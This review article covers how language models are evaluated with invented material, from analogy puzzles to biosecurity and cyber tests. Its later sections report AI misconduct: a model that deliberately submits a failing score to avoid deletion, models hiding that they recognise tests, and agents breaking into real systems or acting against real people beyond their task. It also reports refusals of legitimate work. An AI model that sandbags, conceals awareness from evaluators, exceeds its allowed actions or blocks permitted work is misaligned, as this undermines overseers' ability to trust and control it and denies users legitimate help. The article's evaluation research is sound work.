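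Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, scrambled 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet and used made-up alphabets of symbols. People averaged 75% and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%, and all three got worse as the alphabet became stranger. Yet in a comprehension check, GPT-4 could almost always name the letter before or after a given one. Lewis and Mitchell suggested that GPT models solve the ordinary puzzles because similar sequences appear in their training data, rather than by abstract analogy.

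### Was the problem analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that solving the scrambled puzzles requires converting letters into positions by counting through a list, which language models do badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs.

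In one puzzle, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the model has to change "k w b f" the same way. Its program looked up the letters' positions in the scrambled alphabet, which went from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17. The model inferred that the last letter moves two places and correctly answered "k w b t".

In the final version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the scrambled puzzles without code. A version that could run code solved 22.5% when told not to run any. When it was allowed to run code, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of 196 people. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step without code also improved its accuracy, but by much less. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4 with code did about as well on a new alphabet, so it wasn't just remembering the puzzles that Hodel and West had published.

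According to the error counts in the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles, but its accuracy varied widely between puzzle types. It solved 19 of the 20 puzzles that involved replacing the last letter, but none of the 20 that involved repairing a faulty sequence. In 16 of those 20, its answer fitted a different but valid rule. It also failed nine of ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence by two steps. In those nine it hadn't used code to measure the step, which supports the explanation about counting.

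Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reject this explanation. They argue that a solver needs to know only what "next" means in the given alphabet, not that *b* is the sixth letter. They also point out that the program turns a strange letter puzzle into a familiar number puzzle. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. This is much the same question as whether translating a disguised planning task back into ordinary words counts as reasoning.

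Difficulty with counting explains errors on the two-step puzzles better than errors on the one-step ones, because GPT-4 could already name the next letter. But it identified the distance between two letters correctly only 10.8% of the time, when random guesses from −2 to 2 would score at least 20%. So it often failed to recognise that one letter came just after another. Webb and colleagues treat this ability as incidental to the task, but it could equally be part of it, since much of solving an analogy is noticing how the two strings in the example are related.

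Lewis and Mitchell's second paper also includes a test that doesn't involve counting through an alphabet. In the original digit grids, the missing cell was always at the bottom right. When they moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, although it could identify where the gap was. People scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the changed ones. But replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's accuracy (79%), which is difficult to explain if it was recalling number sequences.

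### Children, adults and a moving human standard

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave simple letter puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four models. They then repeated the puzzles with Greek letters and with a list of symbols such as "* @ %". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

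| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

GPT-4o scored far higher than the children with ordinary letters but clearly lower with symbols. Which of them is better at analogies depends on whether one compares how high their scores are or how consistent they are across letters and symbols.

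Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which symbol comes one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly at this with the symbol alphabet, so difficulty with this side demand could explain much of its drop on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did well with all three alphabets, but its score on the analogies still fell. So a drop can have different causes in different models.

Hodel and West don't think a comparison with people can settle whether a model reasons at all. Adults would beat children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude from this that children can't reason by analogy. They use human scores only to check that the changed puzzles are still fair.

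Human scores also vary between studies, so a model can match "human performance" in one and fall short of it in another. The people tested by Webb and colleagues got 51.5% of the two-step scrambled puzzles right, well below the 75% in Lewis and Mitchell's study. The puzzles differed, and so did the conditions. Webb and colleagues paid $3 for at most ten minutes, while Lewis and Mitchell paid $7 for 20 to 30 minutes and warned that they would withhold payment from anyone who failed the attention checks.

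### The same puzzles in 2026

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave Webb and colleagues' scrambled puzzles to five newer models, with 600 puzzles for each step size (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*).

| Model | One step (%) | Two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
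| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.4 has nearly solved the test, and four of the five models beat the earlier human score of 51.5% on two-step puzzles. Repairing a faulty sequence is still hard for some models. On the two-step version of that task, Qwen3.8 scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%.

These results refute any claim that language models inherently can't solve the scrambled puzzles. They don't settle who was right about GPT-4, since a better model would pass whether GPT-4's weakness was in counting or in analogy. The puzzles have also been online for years and use a single scrambled alphabet, so some of the models may have trained on them. Long and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence of general reasoning ability.

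Looking inside a model can provide evidence that scores can't. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes experiments on small models with letter puzzles in the normal alphabet. The researchers copied internal activity from a puzzle about the next letter into one about the previous letter, to find the parts of the model that carry the rule. They also scored each letter of the answer separately. After two examples of the previous-letter rule, a Gemma model had learned which part to copy, but usually not how to change the rest. It got the unchanged last letter right every time, but the letter it had to change only 23.6% of the time.

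### People also reason worse about strange content

Human reasoning depends on content too. When told that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, many people accept that some students write essays. Far fewer accept the conclusion if "write essays" becomes "are professors", although both arguments have the same invalid form.

The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. Checking the rule requires turning over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D but pick 3 rather than 7. They do much better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* cites an earlier study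 in which even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

In that paper, Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of such problems to people and to models including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both handled very simple inferences well, even from premises like "puddles are bigger than seas". On arguments like the one about students, both did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. On the card task, people did no better than chance overall, though the slowest 15% of them beat chance when the rules were realistic. The large models generally did better than people on this task. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree and sensitive to content in both people and models.

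The similarity between the mistakes of models and people doesn't prove a common cause. Lampinen and colleagues point out that models may imitate human mistakes in their training text. Models and people may instead have both learned to favour believable conclusions because these are usually right.

### Is a perfectly steady score a fair demand?

An argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject, so it is fair to count errors however strange the names are. Concluding that anyone whose score falls can't reason is much less fair, because by that standard most people, including many mathematicians, can't reason.

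A better standard is how much people's scores drop on the same items. Some models still do badly by this standard. When the alphabet was scrambled or an animal in a picture had an extra leg, people's scores barely fell, while those of the models of the time fell much more. But people and models have to be compared separately on each task, under conditions that suit both. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people who had received instructions and practice beat models that had received neither on deeply nested sentences. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did at least as well as people.

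If the question is whether to rely on a model, the size of the drop matters, whatever caused it and whether or not people have the same weakness. A program that does a company's accounts shouldn't make more mistakes when a customer has an unusual name, even if a human accountant would.

### What a pass rules out

If the items are really new and the answers are hard to guess, a high score rules out stored answers to those items. If the test changes a rule, a high score also rules out a routine that works only under the usual rule. The score does not show how the model succeeded or how far the success extends. Models scored 64% on an exam about the Glianorex, an invented organ, with no source of facts about it. A model can also remove a repeated letter without understanding the scrambled alphabet.

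It is a mistake, however, to dismiss a pass because the model used an unusual method, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person would add that way, whereas one with a giant table of memorised sums can't. It is more useful to ask how many kinds of change the method still works under.

Adding more changes eventually makes the puzzles too hard for people as well. When Lewis and Mitchell added one more complication, such as reversing the order of the letters, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%. Failing puzzles that hard is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability that people have.

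### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are new in a different way from invented puzzles, which usually have an unfamiliar form but a well-known method of solution. An open problem is stated in the ordinary language of its field, but nobody knows the solution.

AI systems solved some open problems in 2026. A model's proof of an open conjecture provides a kind of evidence that a score gap can't. The model could not have memorised the proof unless someone had already published one that every specialist overlooked. It might guess that the conjecture is true, but it couldn't guess every step of a long proof that a computer then checks line by line. Open problems also use the field's normal terms, so nobody has to ask whether odd names or extra tokens affected the result.

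A model that finds such a proof may well rely on techniques from earlier papers. Mathematicians do too, so a definition of reasoning that excluded using earlier techniques would exclude nearly all of mathematics.

However, solving an open problem shows only that a system can succeed, and nobody can calculate how often it does unless developers also report the problems their models failed to solve. Open problems also have no familiar version to compare them with, so they can't show how much of a model's score on ordinary questions comes from memory. A model that can prove a new theorem may still miscount the legs of a dog in an altered picture, and only a test with altered pictures would reveal that error.

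## What can invented material show about dangerous capabilities?

Invented material can show whether a model can apply a dangerous skill to cases nobody has written about. A model that fails such a test may still be unsafe, because it can help someone cause harm just by recalling hazardous facts.

A familiarity gap therefore means something different when testing for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can discount memorised answers when testing whether a model can reason about chemistry, but not when testing whether it could help a poisoner, because a memorised procedure works as well as one the model derived. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about known hazards correctly and 30% of matching questions about invented ones. It would probably be much less help with something new, but its 80% score on known hazards is still just as worrying.

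### What does a user gain from recall?

The harm from recalled knowledge depends on what the user could have found without the model. Evaluators measure the advantage a model gives, called uplift, by comparing people who have a language model with people who have only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several such trials. In one with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, which could have been chance. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

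Chan and colleagues conclude that models mostly help with digital work, and that the need for practical skill is still a substantial barrier in the laboratory. They also cite a later analysis, according to which this barrier is overstated.

Uplift trials don't separate recall from reasoning, but the difference matters when choosing safeguards. Leaving hazardous papers out of the training data removes some of what a model can recall, but this helps much less if the model can work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Safeguards that look for known hazards have a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on DNA orders have largely relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they may miss a new design with the same function.

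### Which mistake is worse?

A model's score can be too high because it has memorised the test answers, or too low because the test material is odd. But if the model has memorised the hazardous facts themselves, a high score is accurate, because the model could give the same facts to a user.

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating a dangerous capability is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it. Overestimating leads to delay and unnecessary restrictions, which hinder researchers. But a missed capability may reach the public, and the company can't take back the model's weights once it has released them.

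*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a sample report in which a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. A score below 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because novices score 60% and the questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and means the model needs more testing.

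A low score on a test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test is easier than the real task. Invented names or symbols can make a test harder, which makes a low score much weaker evidence. Before evaluators treat such a score as reassuring, they should check that people can still solve the items and that the model does no better in a plainer format.

After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof. Models at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack.

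Memorisation has the opposite effect in a test of good behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. A high score on such a test suggests that the model is safe, so memorised answers make it look safer than it is.

### Public questions, private questions and stand-ins

Biologists can't safely publish a realistic test of whether a model would help with a weapon, because the test would itself be a guide, so evaluators use substitutes. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on many of them for the same four models, including Code World Model (CWM), which Meta was about to release. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

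| | Public multiple choice | Private virology questions | Stand-in knowledge, one right option | Stand-in knowledge, several right options | Stand-in procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 27.3 | 71.8 | 40.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 25.7 | 71.1 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 40.7 | 76.5 | 42.2 | 50.3 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 23.8 | 69.5 | 28.7 | 43.6 |

The public questions are the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a collection covering knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The private virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about problems that arise in laboratory work. Human experts averaged 22% on the virology questions, so even CWM did about as well as they did.

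Most of the fall from 86% on public questions to 27% on private ones probably comes from the question format rather than from contamination. In the virology test, a question can have several right options. On Meta's own private questions, the four models scored 31 to 41 points lower when several options were right than when only one was, although both sets of questions cover the same field.

A fairer comparison is between the public questions and the private stand-in questions that have one right option, where the models lost only 9 to 15 points. Contamination may explain some of this drop, but the private questions may also be harder, because they test knowledge that people normally pick up through lab work. Separating these explanations would require new questions matched to WMDP in difficulty. Scale AI's writers produced a matched set of this kind for school mathematics, GSM1k.

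A stand-in is a harmless organism that resembles a dangerous one in ways that matter for laboratory work. Meta's experts chose 15 stand-ins and wrote 60 detailed procedures, which became 400 multiple-choice questions about predicting, correcting and completing the steps. A model that can do this for a stand-in could presumably do much the same for the dangerous organism it resembles.

Stand-ins reduce the danger of publishing or leaking a test, but they don't make it new to the model. They are real organisms, and scientists may have published plenty about them. The score will overstate the model's ability to help with the dangerous organism if more has been written about the stand-in, and understate it if less has.

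An invented organism would rule out recall, as the exam about the Glianorex, a fictional organ, did. But nobody can grow an invented organism, and its creator has to specify every fact the answer depends on, whereas much laboratory skill consists of knowing what goes wrong without being told. Invented organisms therefore suit questions about drawing conclusions from data, and stand-ins are the better fit for practical work.

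### When no published method exists

Another approach is to give a model software tools and a whole task, then check its finished work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used three such tasks. Published methods exist for the first two, which were to design pieces of DNA that join into a longer sequence and to program a laboratory robot to join such pieces. The third was to get a DNA order past a supplier's safety checks, which has no published method.

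The next table shows the average percentage of marks for the experts and for the four models with a score on every task.

| | Design DNA pieces | Program the robot | Get past the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 100 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 51 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76 | 57 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75 | 73 | 44 |
| Human experts | 33 | 20 | 22 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems. The scores fit this, except that Qwen3.5 did as well at getting past the checks, the third task, as at programming the robot. The third task doesn't seem to be simply harder, because experts found the two about equally hard, yet the other three models did clearly worse on the third. But only nine experts tried the robot task and 13 the other, so their averages are rough. The third task is also the only one without a published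 method, and it differs from the other two in many other ways, so it can't establish a general weakness.

For a safety decision, it matters more that models scored between 39% and 78% with no published method to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every expert. This comparison probably favours the models, because the experts had to write code for tasks they would normally do by hand or with specialised software.

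The missing scores are a problem too. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt at the third task, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals from the scores, which is better than counting them as failures. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that prompt, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone got round the safeguard.

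The robot task also shows how a test can understate a model's skill. The team had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real robot, with a person passing on any error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model had done worse in simulation, and Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it didn't always check its work with the simulator it was given.

### What do model reports disclose?

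Meta's report is fairly open about what its tests leave out. It states that its biological tests don't cover every skill that could matter, and that its cyber tests gave the models only basic tools and no realistic company network. It also gives refusal rates and model settings, and explains that the team didn't retrain the models to remove their safeguards, which a determined attacker might do. But it doesn't list possible training on the public questions as a limitation in either field.

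This gap matters less than it might, because Meta was asking whether CWM would add to the risk from models that anyone can already download. If the other three models had seen more of the public questions than CWM had, the comparison would make CWM look less capable than it is. But CWM also scored lowest in every private column of the first table, where leaked answers are much less likely.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and set out 28 criteria in STREAM that would make reports like this easier to judge. Under these criteria, a report should explain which threat each test is about, give a sample question, and state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent. It should also say whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. Other criteria cover which safeguards were active and which people the model is compared with. Developers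 can leave out sensitive details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

The standard applies only to how a test is reported, so a flawed test can get full marks if the report describes it well enough. The summary checklist has no item on contamination. It would be easy to add one that covers when the test questions were written, whether they have ever been public, and whether anyone has searched the training data for them.

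### Fictional requests as a test of judgement

Invented scenarios can also test whether a model notices that a request is dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 107 tasks, of which 46 are fictional high-risk scenarios and 61 are legitimate tasks adapted from published research. The people and projects in the fictional scenarios are made up, but the hazard is real, because otherwise the model would have no danger to notice. One scenario asks for help producing a protein without naming it, and only the attached data file reveals that the protein is a toxin.

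The team tested 16 agents, each combining a model with software that lets it act. The agents refused between 1% and 62% of the fictional requests with hidden hazards, and between 7% and 74% of the legitimate requests. Nearly all of them refused legitimate requests more often than hazardous ones.

The two refusal rates were strongly correlated (0.91), so the systems that caught more hazards were mostly those that refused more overall. General caution also helped some models score well on invented terms.

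Wintermute and colleagues attribute most of this to wording. Developers run automatic filters that can block a request before the model reasons about it, and words like "pathogen" seem to trigger them. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model declined only 4%.

When a model complies with a fictional dangerous request, it may have failed to detect the hazard, or it may have detected it and complied anyway. To find out which, the team asked the models to judge each request instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the dangerous requests, compared with 13% before. This small improvement suggests that the models failed to detect most of the hazards, but the team calls the estimate preliminary because filters blocked so many requests.

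The dangerous and legitimate tasks are not matched in wording, which affects the comparison. A stricter design would use the same request with a harmless data file and then with a hazardous one. A filter that checks only the wording of the request would treat both cases alike, so any difference in refusals would have to come from the data.

### Hacking puzzles and networks built for the test

Cyber evaluators have long used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cybench is a public collection of 40 such challenges from past competitions. Contestants often publish their solutions, so a model's training data may include the solution to a challenge it is tested on.

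Meta gave its four models ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, and they solved between 7 and 11 of the 40. On 12 private challenges about exploiting flaws in programs, they solved one or two. The lower success rate on the private set is consistent with contamination, but 12 challenges are too few to show a clear difference, and the private set covers a narrower and possibly harder skill. Meta can create new versions of each private challenge by changing how the program arranges its memory, which stops a model from reusing exact values from an old solution but not from reusing the method.

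A paired design would suit this field well. An evaluator could take a known challenge and make a new version that keeps the flaw but changes the hidden text, the background story and the names in the program. The published solution, adjusted for the new names, should still work, so software can check that the new version is solvable. If a model solves the original but not the new version, it probably recognised the original.

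The new names would have to be meaningful, though. In one of Meta's other tests, the vulnerable part of a program is called `processUpload()`, so any reader can tell what it does. Replacing that name with a random string would make the challenge harder for people too.

Evaluators can also build a whole network for the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges.

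The lower success rate on the network doesn't show that the model depended on published solutions to the challenges, because a task with more steps is harder for its length alone. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each step right and couldn't recover from a mistake, it would finish all 32 steps only about 38% of the time.

The Last Ones has weak defences. For Zero Energy, its hardest network so far, the AI Security Institute strengthened the security and did not deliberately plant any way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. The institute says both Astra models did original security research along the way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2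 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

This is strong evidence that the skill extends beyond published solutions, since even the network's builders had not prepared a solution. The models must have drawn on general knowledge of how networks and software fail, as a human attacker would.

The result is limited by how easy the target was. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. This made the task easier but did not show the models how to finish it. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

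Another way to test for new solutions is to have models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, as the security company Irregular does in its FrontierCyber test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Like an open problem in mathematics, an unknown flaw has no published solution and needs no invented names. But a flaw stops being unknown once somebody reports it, so these items go out of date even faster than invented ones.

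### Does the model believe the scenario?

Unlike an invented word, an invented scenario can fail because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a test of skill, the model might hold back, and a low score would then be no evidence that it lacks the skill. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

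Models now often recognise tests. IAPS cites results from the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting how often a model mentions being tested can therefore greatly underestimate how often it recognises a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that Claude Mythos has acted as if it knew it was in a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

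The 80% figure also needs a control, namely how often the model mistakes real use for a test.

Such mistakes can do damage. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal this.

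These incidents are a good reason to take bad behaviour in a fictional scenario seriously, even though the model may have known that nobody could get hurt. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can mistake a real situation for one.

### Does recognising a test make models behave better?

Some experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it.

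peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler method on a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

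By contrast, a larger comparison found that safety tests made models look less safe than they were in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests put agents in long tasks where they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

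Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. A model that thinks it is being tested for persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

This may explain why Fable 5.2 responded so strongly to one added line. The line announced a test and also gave its purpose, which was to measure behaviour. But the models and tasks were different, so the explanation needs to be tested directly.

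The rate of bad behaviour in a fictional scenario could be too high or too low, depending on what the model thinks the scenario is for, so evaluators can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the rate. A result is more convincing if it stays about the same when the evaluator changes the hints about the scenario's purpose.

### Making scenarios more realistic

One remedy is to make the scenario closer to real use, but this can be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the agents used this access against real targets, and that they took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet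 access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October it was able to resume most of its work.

These controls may make the tests less realistic, since an agent may notice that most of the internet is missing. Invented companies and people are safer targets than real ones because a search finds nothing about them, but this also makes them less convincing.

Developers can avoid some of this trade-off by studying behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which shows how far to trust a given test for a given model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, simulated deployment and monitoring during training and real use. Monitoring doesn't require a fictional scenario, but it can detect a dangerous action only after a model has attempted it, and the rarest and most serious situations may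 never come up.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to look inside models as well as test their behaviour, because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely on behaviour alone. With that access, an evaluator could look for signs that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't write this down, or suppress the recognition and run the scenario again. Suppressing it might also disturb other behaviour, so the evaluator would need to make an equally large but unrelated change as a control.
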